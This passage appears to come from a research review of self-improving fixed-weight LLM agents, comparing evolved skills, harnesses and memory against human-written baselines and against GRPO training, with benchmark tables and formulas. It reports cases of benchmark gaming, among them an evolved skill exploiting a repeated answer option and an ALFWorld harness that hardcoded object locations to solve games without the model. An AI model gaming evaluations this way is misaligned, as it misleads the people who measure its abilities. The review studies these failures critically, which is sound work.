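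The BFCL results need particular caution because the benchmark is unreliable. In a blind audit, two model-based reviewers found clear defects in 146 of the 240 held-out cases, and nearly all of these defects would cause a correct response to be marked wrong. The study also covers only one small model and two benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about what a frontier model could do with its own transcripts. It is still strong evidence that a before-and-after comparison can overstate what an agent learned from experience.

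### Evolved skills against a few lines from a person

A person can also write the notes, and these are a hard baseline to beat. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared skills, harnesses, models and budgets in nearly 900,000 runs on nine benchmarks. It tested SkillOpt and Trace2Skill. Trace2Skill starts from a human-written skill of 17 to 85 words and distils a new version from successful and failed runs. Qwen3.5-9B built all the skills in the main study.

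On five of seven benchmarks, the skill that Trace2Skill evolved was no better than the few human-written lines it started from. On one set of standard operating procedures, the human-written lines scored 62.0 and the evolved skill 49.2. The same lines also beat SkillOpt by 10 to 15 points on three question-answering benchmarks. The evolved skill was clearly better on only one benchmark, a version of HotpotQA where the agent has to search for evidence. It scored 60.6 against 48.9, although the method's own validation step had rejected it.

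Some skills that raised scores contained the wrong lesson. In a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, one answer option appeared in multiple questions and was correct every time. The evolved skill included a rule for choosing it, which raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions with that option and lowered it from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. Testing on held-out questions with the same flaw can't reveal this kind of shortcut, because it works on them too.

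Skills could also fail when moved to another model. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on a HotpotQA task that supplied the evidence fell from 62.0% to 13.6% when it used a skill that SkillOpt had optimized for Qwen3.5-9B. The model still found the answer about as often as before, but the skill made it fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts, which the scorer marked wrong.

Experience can't supply a fact the agent never encountered, either. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a skill built from the facts in the training questions raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 5.0% to 6.3%. A short human-written skill instructed the model to request information when it didn't recall the answer, which removed most of the wrong guesses. Accuracy reached 60.0% once the harness answered these requests with passages from the cited sources.

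Evolved skills sometimes helped. On the operating procedures, Qwen3.5-9B would make a payment even when a required condition didn't hold, and the environment gave no error. SkillOpt's skill added the missing check and raised the score by 13.3 points, even in a harness that returned execution errors and allowed retries. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the skill writer, Trace2Skill beat the human-written skill on this benchmark, but SkillOpt produced a worse skill than before. Jin and colleagues conclude that a better writer isn't enough and that the agent needs guidance or information from outside its own experience.

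### Lessons that apply too widely

A lesson can help on tasks like the one it came from but do harm on others. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) added free-form lessons to an agent's memory one at a time. They tested each lesson on the original task, similar tasks where it should help, tasks that looked similar but where it shouldn't apply, and tasks the agent could already solve. Many lessons helped on the similar tasks but did harm on those that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and errors accumulated as the agent saved more lessons. Narrowing when a harmful lesson applied often reduced the harm while keeping the benefit.

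Zhao and colleagues describe a lesson that became too broad when an agent saved it as a skill. In WebShop, an agent must click back from a results page before starting a new search. An agent that had broken this rule noted it correctly in its reflection, but the skill it saved was to always go back from a results page, so an agent following it could never open a product.

Tang and colleagues propose to test a lesson before saving it. Their harness writes each lesson as a hypothesis h with a condition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a way to check it. It then runs the agent with and without the lesson on 8 cases where the lesson should help, 16 designed to break it and 16 that the agent already solves. The agent saves the lesson only if

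G(h) ≥ 0.03, P(h) ≤ 0.05 and D(h) ≤ 0.01.

G is the average gain on the first set, P is the share of the second set in which the lesson fails, and D is the average loss on the third. If the failures cluster in one identifiable kind of case, the harness narrows the condition once and retests the lesson.

In one run, 104 of 380 candidate lessons passed all the tests and were saved. Another 101 improved performance enough but failed other tests. These lessons failed in 22.8% of adversarial cases, which are designed to make a lesson fail, compared with 1.3% for the saved lessons. An agent that kept every lesson with a measured benefit would have saved all 101. Removing the 16 adversarial cases from the procedure raised the share of saved lessons that were harmful from 3.6% to 10.6% and lowered success on WebArena from 39.8% to 37.4%. These comparisons within the method are more informative than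 its lead over rival agents, because many of the rivals ran on different models. The method also needs dozens of checkable test cases for every lesson, which is realistic for code and databases but less so for much ordinary work.

### A harness that carried over

The strongest counterexample to the negative results is *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which optimizes a harness before deployment, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model. A coding agent reads transcripts from a small batch of training tasks, including successful ones, and investigates the failures in the transcripts and the harness code. It then writes a patch to the prompt, a tool, or the code that runs the loop. If the score on the batch improves, the system tries the patched harness on separate development tasks. Another agent then compares the runs before and after the patch and records which tasks the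 patch fixed and which it broke. The next version of the harness can combine parts of any earlier versions.

The split between training and test tasks was demanding. GAIA2 simulates the phone and digital life of a fictional person, and the training, development and test tasks involved different fictional people. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the tasks in each set came from different code repositories. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, had no natural groups, so Park and colleagues split it at random. The scores are averages over three test runs.

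| Held-out test set | Original harness | AutoSaddler |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 (300 tasks) | 53.0% | 62.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (237 tasks) | 37.3% | 46.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (40 tasks) | 40.0% | 50.0% |

The optimized GAIA2 harness also worked with a weaker model. When Park and colleagues replaced Opus 4.6 with Claude Haiku 4.5, the same harness still beat the original by 5.6 points. A second optimization run with Opus reached 58.6%, so the improvement wasn't limited to one run, though its size varied.

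AutoSaddler had no control like the one in Mitra and Saluja's study, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from reading failures. Extra search alone seems unlikely to explain the gain, because AutoSaddler used about 1,000 task runs on GAIA2, while two other automatic optimizers, GEPA and Meta-Harness, used about 2,800 each and scored 54.6% and 53.2%.

Its success depended heavily on rejecting patches that didn't generalize. Without the development tasks and the before-and-after comparison, the final GAIA2 score was 50.6%, below the original harness's score. That version fixed about as many failed development tasks as the full system, but it broke more previously solved tasks. One of its patches added a tool for progress messages and forced the agent to use it in place of the normal message tool, and the share of previously solved tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%. The full system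 had produced a similar patch early on and rejected it.

### What could reconcile the results

None of these experiments varies everything that separates AutoSaddler from the failures, but they do offer some evidence on the likely causes.

Feedback helps most when it is used to decide which changes the agent keeps. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, better information about each failure raised held-out scores only slightly. For AutoSaddler and Tang and colleagues' memory system, tests on other tasks caught changes that would have done harm. But such tests can't help if no good lesson has been proposed. SkillOpt checked its edits on validation tasks throughout Zhao and colleagues' study, and its held-out scores were steadier than the other methods' but rarely rose much. A useless lesson can also pass a test on a few dozen cases, as the directory reminder did on BFCL.

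A stronger model should write better lessons. With Evo-Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had lower error rates than Qwen3.5-27B in 10 of 12 comparisons. AutoSaddler used a strong model with access to full logs and source code to investigate each failure. When Park and colleagues replaced that investigation with a single model call, the GAIA2 score fell from 62.0% to 57.8%. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol got worse on WebShop after learning from its failures, so lessons from a strong model don't always help on new tasks. The agent must also be able to follow the lessons, which may be harder for a model with 9 billion weights.

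Access to successes has the most direct support, because Zhao and colleagues varied it within one study and saw larger gains when successes were available, although task difficulty also differed. Their main experiment removed every success and selected tasks that the agent consistently failed. AutoSaddler learned from both successful and failed runs on ordinary tasks, and it started from an agent that could already solve about half of the GAIA2 test set, so it had working behaviour to preserve and extend. An agent with no successes has to invent the whole procedure, which is when its notes are least reliable.

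The kind of change may also matter. Most of the disappointing methods added advice, which helps only if the agent recognises when to use it. AutoSaddler could also repair a tool or add a new one. On GAIA2, its changes to code and control logic fixed about as many failures as its changes to text (55% versus 58%) and broke fewer working tasks (8% versus 17%). When Park and colleagues removed the rules that steered it towards different kinds of patch, 91.5% of its patches were text edits and the test score fell to 56.9%.

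## Does improvement continue with more experience and compute, or level off?

An agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, even if it learns nothing. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K for a success rate p and K attempts. Optimizing a harness also takes many attempts, so a rising score may come from the extra attempts rather than a better harness. To tell these apart, researchers need a baseline agent that uses the same budget only to retry the task.

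In 2023, Reflexion beat an agent that retried without reflections on ALFWorld. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies that optimize whole harnesses mostly skipped such a comparison, and then runs one.

### Editing the harness against trying again

Wang and colleagues compared four ways to spend a budget of K attempts per task:

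- In parallel sampling, the agent makes K independent attempts with the same harness and submits one of them. If unit tests are available, it submits an attempt that passes them. Otherwise the model picks the attempt it thinks is best.
- In sequential refinement, the agent reads a summary of its last attempt before making the next one. The harness stays the same.
- In harness evolution, the agent attempts a whole set of tasks, and a second agent then edits the harness that all the tasks share. This repeats for K rounds.
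- In harness scaling, the second agent edits the harness between attempts at a single task, for use on that task only.

The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected 89-task version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and K was 5. Every method started from a minimal harness whose only tool was a command line. The table averages the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@5 is the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts.

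| Method | No unit tests, pass@1 | Unit tests, pass@1 | Unit tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (one attempt) | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without unit tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3 to 69.7.

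The unit-test scores of 82.0 for parallel sampling and 69.7 for harness evolution aren't directly comparable. Parallel sampling used the tests to pick the best of five attempts, which is why its score is the same in both columns, while harness evolution's score is for a single attempt. When both methods get credit for any success in five attempts, they are only 3 points apart. Five rounds of edits raised the success rate of a single attempt by only about 2 points, from 67.6 to 69.7, so nearly all of the remaining gain came from having several attempts.

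Doubling the budget to ten with Claude Opus 4.6 didn't change the results much. With unit tests, harness scaling scored 94.4 on pass@10 and sequential refinement scored 93.1, a difference within the variation between runs.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an evolved harness helps on new tasks. They evolved it on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the other 34. The average score on those 34 was 63.2 both before and after. The edits may have been too specific to help on new tasks. In one task, the agent had to recover data from a damaged database log, but it destroyed the log by opening the database before making a backup. The second agent added a rule against this, and the next attempt succeeded. The rule is correct, but few other tasks need it. Many edits of this kind saved time on tasks the agent could already solve, while the same group of hard tasks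 stayed unsolved.

Gains may still transfer to closely related tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a four-round search on three tasks about optimizing computer systems. The harness raised the average score by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks in the same family, but showed no clear gain on unrelated families.

### Games where editing the harness wins

The result reversed on two sets of games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small visual games with no instructions, so the agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. On its 25 public games, Wang and colleagues compared sequential refinement with harness scaling, starting both from a strong existing harness. Letting the agent write its own notes, skills and tools raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, a relative improvement of about 80% for both.

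Tools accounted for much of this. With notes alone, the two models reached 59.3 and 25.9. In one game, the agent has to match symbols made of small squares. GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols, and with only notes, it took 1,415 actions without getting past the second of six levels. When it could write tools, it wrote a short program to read the pixels and compare the symbols under rotation and reflection, and it won the game in 256 actions.

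The 80% figure somewhat overstates how many more problems the agents could solve. The score for each level is

min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²),

so an agent that needs half as many actions can get up to four times the score. Counted in levels completed, Claude Opus 4.8 went from an average of 4.5 to 6.2 out of 7.3, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 3.5 to 4.8, a gain of just under 40% for each. The budget was also a number of game actions, and running a search program between moves doesn't use any. The comparison therefore matches experience of the game but not compute.

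EdgeBench provides a stricter test of compute. In its game tasks, the agent writes a program to play a game such as NetHack, submits it, and uses the score to improve it. Both methods had 12 hours, including any time spent editing the harness. Harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4, or about 11% overall.

In the EdgeBench runs, harness scaling was behind sequential refinement in six of the ten combinations of model and game after two hours, but in only three by the end, so stopping early would have hidden the benefit. Some runs levelled off. On a theme-park game, GPT-5.4 reached 50.0 after six hours and gained nothing in the next six. On NetHack, Claude Opus 4.8 was still improving between hours 10 and 12.

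Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to the games' novelty, detailed feedback and greater room for improvement. On Terminal-Bench, the models already do well and a command line is enough for most solvable tasks, so the remaining failures may come from the models' reasoning. Wang and colleagues also mention that developers may have trained the models for Terminal-Bench. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments changed several things at once. The game results measure harness scaling, where the agent improves on the same game it is playing, so they don't contradict the flat score on new Terminal-Bench tasks.

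### What a higher score consists of

A matched budget can account for extra attempts, but an evolved harness may also contain shortcuts that work only on one benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain on the tasks used for evolution into three parts:

- T = score of the original harness with extra compute − score of the original harness
- O = score of the evolved harness − its score with detected shortcuts disabled
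- G = score of the evolved harness with shortcuts disabled − score of the original harness with extra compute

T, O and G add up to the total gain. T is the part that extra compute alone could produce, O is the part attributed to overfitting, and G is the remainder. Because some shortcuts may go undetected, O is a lower bound on overfitting and G is an upper bound on general improvement.

In 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra compute for 14%. In the most extreme case, an ALFWorld harness for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights grew to 503 lines of code, including a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. It solved every game in the search set without calling the language model. If S can include programs like this, it is hard to argue that improvement on a simple benchmark has a limit in principle,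 although here the program replaced the agent's skill instead of improving it.

Labelling code as overfitting takes some judgement, since a person programming a household robot might also list where tomatoes are usually kept. The remainder, G, does not guarantee general improvement either. In two of the settings on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, Ding and colleagues attributed the entire gain to G, but the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

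The agent may also become more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without solving any new ones. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested for this by giving each agent up to 128 attempts at each task. If an optimized harness makes new tasks solvable, the agent using it should still solve more tasks than the original agent when both get many attempts.

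On LawBench, where the model predicts the criminal charges in a case, the gain from an optimized harness mostly disappeared as the number of attempts increased. With the optimized harness, GPT-OSS-20B scored 16 points higher than the larger GPT-OSS-120B on a single attempt, but the larger model caught up at 11 attempts and led by 60% to 56% at 64. Compared with its original harness, the smaller model gained 25 points on a single attempt and only 3 at 64. It solved 7 tasks that it had never solved with the original harness and failed 4 that it had.

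When the agent could gather information, a better harness sometimes let it solve tasks it couldn't solve with the original. One HotpotQA question required finding the producer of the film *Blow Out*. With the original harness, the agent repeated the question as its second search and never found the producer's page in 128 attempts. With the optimized harness, it searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly 122 times. Across hard HotpotQA questions, however, the agent solved 71% at least once in 128 attempts with the original harness, and 71% and 73% with two optimized ones. A larger model with the original harness solved 78%. The gain was larger on hard AppWorld tasks, where the share solved rose from 83% to between 89% and 92%.

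Greater reliability helps users, who usually want an agent's first attempt to work. It matters less to the question of whether improvement levels off, because an agent that only becomes more reliable will stop improving once it succeeds every time on the tasks it is already capable of solving.

### Runs that stop early

Several recent studies report that most of the improvement comes in the first few rounds. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, followed SkillOpt as it edited a skill for SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark. After 40 rounds, the skill answered 82.00% of unseen questions correctly. Their stopping rule ended the run at round 4 and returned the skill from round 1, which scored 82.43% and had used 91.6% fewer tokens.

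The rule is a running bet against further progress. For each validation question i in round u, let X_{u,i} be +1 if the proposed edit turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes. The bettor's wealth is the product

W = Π [1 + λ(ε − X_{u,i})],

where ε = 0.01 is the smallest average gain worth having and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.4, a broken answer multiplies the wealth by about 1.40, a repaired one by 0.60, and an unchanged one by 1.004. A new bet starts every round, and the loop stops when any of them reaches 20. A single flat round is weak evidence, but a series of edits that break as much as they fix soon ends the run.

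The method assumes that once the expected gain falls below ε, it stays there. Yin and colleagues' own results include a run that improved again after an apparent plateau, so the rule can identify a good time to stop spending but can't prove that no further improvement was possible. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two agents with the same model and the same successful first update, one of which can still improve while the other never will. If updates are unrestricted, then, early success alone doesn't show whether an agent can keep improving.

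More rounds can also make an agent worse. In *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a report on an agent for live-stream shopping, developers approved each round of edits. Accuracy rose from 82.4 to 92.6 in two rounds. The next two rounds added rules for rare cases and lowered accuracy, a separate effectiveness score, or both. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a more serious failure. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own harness a way to shorten long histories, but this deleted information it needed and made its runs longer. The model mistook the longer runs for useless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. Its average score ended 9.2 points below where it started.

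More varied experience doesn't reliably lead to more improvement. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) reports that existing methods don't consistently produce a better harness from a larger pool of tasks. Some short runs do work well. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 54% to 66% in five rounds, with gains on held-out tasks too, but five rounds are too few to tell whether the improvement would have continued.

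### Why a run might stop

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a plateau. Two small Qwen models planned multi-day trips, and a larger model proposed edits to their harness. The 4-billion-weight model's score rose from 0.156 to 0.292 over 13 rounds, and the 9-billion-weight model's rose from 0.305 to 0.390 over 5. Both also improved on held-out trips.

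An undelivered plan scores zero, so the score equals the share of plans delivered multiplied by the average quality of a delivered plan. If the harness only gets the agent to finish more often, the score can't rise above the average quality of the plans it already writes. For the smaller model, delivery rose from 59% to 88%, and failures from loops or exhausted step limits fell from 64% to 37% of attempts. But finished but poor plans rose from 10% to 28% of attempts, and quality barely changed on trips that the model could plan with either harness. The larger model already delivered 97% of its plans and did write better ones, though a quarter of its attempts still ended in a poor plan.

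This is not enough evidence to conclude that fixed weights limit improvement. The model that proposed the edits received plenty of data about loops and blocked actions but no summary of why the scorer had marked down finished plans. A better summary might have led to further improvement, as might a run longer than five rounds.

Measurement noise can also distort these curves, because picking the best of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Tian and colleagues show that for K candidates with noise of size s, the winner's score is too high by at most s√(2 ln K) on average. One run of their benchmark has noise of 0.023, so the score of the best of 10 to 30 candidates could be inflated by up to 0.05 or 0.06 on average, more than half of the larger model's total gain. They avoided most of this inflation by averaging four runs and measuring each winner again. A study that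 doesn't take such steps may report early progress followed by a plateau when much of the progress was luck.

A flat result can also come from allocating attempts badly. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided an ALFWorld prompt into four parts: the agent's role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and rules for controlling itself. An optimizer split 64 attempts evenly across the parts but changed nothing, because 16 attempts per part were too few to test and accept even one edit. The final success rate of 65.7% was not statistically different from the original 64.2%.

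When the optimizer spent 32 attempts on the control rules alone, success rose to 76.1%. The useful rules were simple, such as not repeating an action after the game reports that nothing happened. That mistake had trapped the early agent in the kitchen. Optimizing any other part alone made no significant difference. With all 64 attempts on the control rules, success was 72.4%, no longer a statistically significant gain, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On WebShop, concentrating the budget didn't help. Still, the ALFWorld result suggests that a curve may be flat because the optimizer had too few attempts to accept a change.

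### Twenty to forty rounds of experience

Most of these runs are short and use small models. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a long learning curve for frontier agents. Its agents keep fixed weights and start every game with an empty context, but they can use the tools, strategies and notes saved after earlier games. After each round of training games, the same model reads the transcripts and feedback and revises the tools, strategies and notes. It never sees the held-out games used to measure its progress.

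In the harder of two chess settings, the opponent was Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to reduced skill. A score of 100 means winning every game, and a draw counts as half a win. Over 20 rounds, Claude Fable 5's score on held-out games rose from 37.5 to 73.3, Claude Opus 5's from 25.0 to 66.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from near 0 to 36.9. The final scores average the last five checkpoints, while the starting scores come from only 12 games each, so they are rough. Several other models changed little, and a few got worse. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller.

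The ranking changed with the game. Claude Opus 4.8 improved a lot at Hex, a board game about connecting two sides, but got worse at Go. Over 40 rounds of NetHack, a long dungeon game, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to 6,000, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from about 570 to 420.

To estimate where improvement ends, Singh and colleagues fitted this curve to the held-out scores:

Ŝ(C) = S₀ + A · C^h / (C^h + C₅₀^h)

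C is the money spent on learning so far, S₀ is the starting score (here a number, not the saved text), A is the total rise in score, C₅₀ is the cost at which half of that rise has happened, and h controls how sharply the curve bends. They call an agent saturated at the first checkpoint where the curve has completed 90% of its rise. The curve reaches 90% at a cost of 9^(1/h) · C₅₀. They define plasticity as the fitted gain up to that checkpoint divided by the cost of reaching it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest plasticity across the three board games, although Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level.

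Claude Opus 5.5's NetHack curve leveled off at checkpoint 11 of 40, after about $1,070 of learning. But the formula assumes a plateau, because the score approaches S₀ + A as C grows, for any fitted values. The best-fitting curve would level off even if an agent's true score kept growing slowly forever. The fit can therefore estimate where a ceiling would be, but it can't prove that one exists. On the board games, GPT-5.5 was still improving slowly at the end, so its scores hadn't flattened enough to estimate a ceiling.

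The better evidence for a NetHack plateau is that scores did not clearly rise in the 29 rounds after checkpoint 11. Even this evidence is noisy. Each checkpoint had only ten games, with new dungeons every time, and the average ranged from about 3,500 to 16,700 between checkpoints 10 and 40. Three games supplied 69% of the total at checkpoint 10, where the score first jumped. This looks like a plateau within the budget tested, as in Zhao and colleagues' longer runs with failures only, but the noise could hide a slow upward trend.

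Singh and colleagues also had no matched-budget control, which they acknowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its own chess program after the first round, and later versions of the program chose its moves. A model could write such a program without playing any games, so some of the gain may come from the compute spent on programming. The model's score kept rising until checkpoint 12, long after it had begun to rely on the program. Further work on the program therefore helped, but the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra time.

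### Artifacts that agents ignore, and artifacts that fail

An agent's improvement can stall because it doesn't use what it saved. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each move in the chess games had a relevant saved artifact and whether the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Luna ignored its artifacts on about 98% of the moves where one was relevant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 87%. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol ignored theirs on only 2% to 6%. In the board games, agents that used their artifacts more tended to improve more.

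Claude Opus 4.8 used its artifacts about as often as Claude Fable 5 did but played much worse chess. The four agents that frequently used artifacts made fewer mistakes per move than the others, but 83% to 99% of their mistakes happened while a relevant artifact was in use. The artifact may have been wrong for the position, or the agent may have applied it badly. Singh and colleagues didn't remove or swap artifacts in a controlled way, so they can't tell which happened.

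Some individual cases are clearer. From checkpoint 5 on, GPT-5.5 kept adding rules against capturing a particular pawn early with its knight. But its program looked up opening moves in a fixed list before checking the rules, and that list still contained the capture. At checkpoint 20, the program played the move again and lost.

GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem: its notes were harmful when it followed them. It had been losing games by using up its 64 model calls, so by checkpoint 20 its notes included an instruction to play the first listed legal move without comparing the options. In one game it did this on every move, gave away a knight on move 3, and on move 13 allowed checkmate on the next move.

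## How do fixed-weight agents compare with the same models trained by reinforcement learning?

Nearly all the comparisons so far were between fixed-weight agents. They can show that an agent's notes have stopped helping, but not whether training the same model would have improved it more. Finding that out requires testing the same model both ways, which few researchers have done. Those who have usually train the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The best-known result favouring fixed weights is from GEPA, a prompt optimizer that scored higher than GRPO with far fewer attempts.

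### What GRPO learns from a group of rollouts

In GRPO, the agent attempts the same task G times, and the algorithm scores each rollout against the others. If rollout i gets reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

Suppose the agent tries the clean-knife task four times and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, so it is no better than simpler RL at separating useful actions from accidental ones.

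GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. For each token, let w be its probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. The token contributes

min(w · A_i, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i)

to the objective, where clip keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For a token with a positive advantage, raising w above 1 + ε therefore brings no further benefit. Many versions add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

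If all four rollouts fail, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all four succeed. With a success rate p, the chance of a useful group is

P = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculate that for a task with a 5% success rate, a group of eight rollouts is useful only 34% of the time, but a group of 32 is useful 81% of the time.

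Even a useful group of rollouts provides little information about what went wrong. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and on a task with a 5% success rate it carries about 0.3 bits on average, for a rollout that may be thousands of tokens long. A written reflection on a failure can contain far more information, although Zhao and colleagues found that the diagnoses in such reflections are often wrong. GRPO uses no diagnosis and relies on many rollouts instead.

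### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is designed for systems that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each job, such as writing a search query or summarising a document. It changes these prompts and leaves the model's weights fixed.

1. It splits the available tasks into a set for learning and a set for validation, and scores the original prompts on the validation set.
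2. It picks one of the candidate systems found so far and selects one of its prompts to edit.
3. It runs that system on three learning tasks and records the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
4. A language model reads the current prompt and these records, works out what went well or badly, and writes a new version of the prompt.
5. The edited system tries the same three tasks. If its score improves, it joins the pool of candidates and goes through the whole validation set.
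6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

Always editing the best candidate in the second step can trap the search, because that prompt may be hard to improve while a weaker one contains a useful idea. GEPA therefore finds the candidates with the top score on at least one validation task, then drops any that another candidate matches or beats on every task. It picks at random from those that remain, known as a Pareto set, favouring candidates that lead on more tasks. On four benchmarks, this raised the average score of Qwen3-8B by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always edited the best candidate.

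One edited prompt is for the second search in HotpotQA. The original was one line telling the model to turn the question and a summary of the first result into a query. The optimized version explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, so the second should target what is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

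### How much does GEPA's lead over GRPO prove?

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B. Besides HotpotQA, they used HoVer (finding evidence in Wikipedia for a claim), PUPA (getting help from an untrusted model without leaking private information), IFBench (following precise instructions about an answer's format) and two sets of mathematics problems. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark.

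| Benchmark | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, by 6 points on average and by 19 at most. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best prompt, out of 3,593 in total. Counting the whole search, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, which is still a large reduction. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation rather than for writing better prompts.

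I think the result is good evidence that prompt optimization can beat RL on a small budget. It is much weaker evidence that RL's best achievable performance is lower, mainly because GRPO barely improved the model on some benchmarks, gaining one point on HotpotQA and losing one on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues trained for 500 steps, with four questions at a time and 12 rollouts per question. With groups of that size and a pass-or-fail reward, a question with a 5% success rate gives no training signal more than half the time. They tried several values by hand for three of the training settings. They also accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 training steps, the weights changed only 25 times.

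Most of the GRPO runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This probably doesn't explain the gap, since training all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer produced a similar gap. The rollout budget is a more serious limitation. Agrawal and colleagues stopped at 24,000 rollouts and used validation scores for early stopping, but they note that recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands. A longer or better-tuned run might have scored higher than the GRPO results in the table.

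The two methods also learned from different information. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA had its largest leads, it received written feedback listing the relevant documents that the system hadn't found yet, while GRPO received only the score. This advantage is partly fair, because standard GRPO can't use written feedback, but it means the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of storing lessons in text instead of weights. On AIME-2025, the system was a single model call with no intermediate searches to diagnose, and GRPO won by 6 points. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, which each system attempted five times, so the difference is nine answers out of 150.

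Finally, the tasks were short. The longest pipelines made up to three searches in a fixed order, while others used one or two model calls. None required an agent to choose dozens of actions and recover from its own mistakes. Other groups have measured smaller gains from GEPA on longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues found a gain of 4 points on AppWorld, and Park and colleagues found a gain of less than 2 on GAIA2. Both groups used GEPA as the baseline for a rival method, so they had little reason to tune it, and neither experiment included RL.

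### Training an agent inside AppWorld

AppWorld is closer to the work people want agents to do. A task may take dozens of rounds of writing, running and correcting code, and tests then check whether the simulated apps ended up in the right state. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights directly in this environment.

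Their algorithm, LOOP, starts with several rollouts of the same task and gives each one the fraction of tests it passes as its reward. It then compares each rollout with the average of the others,

A_i = r_i − (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j,

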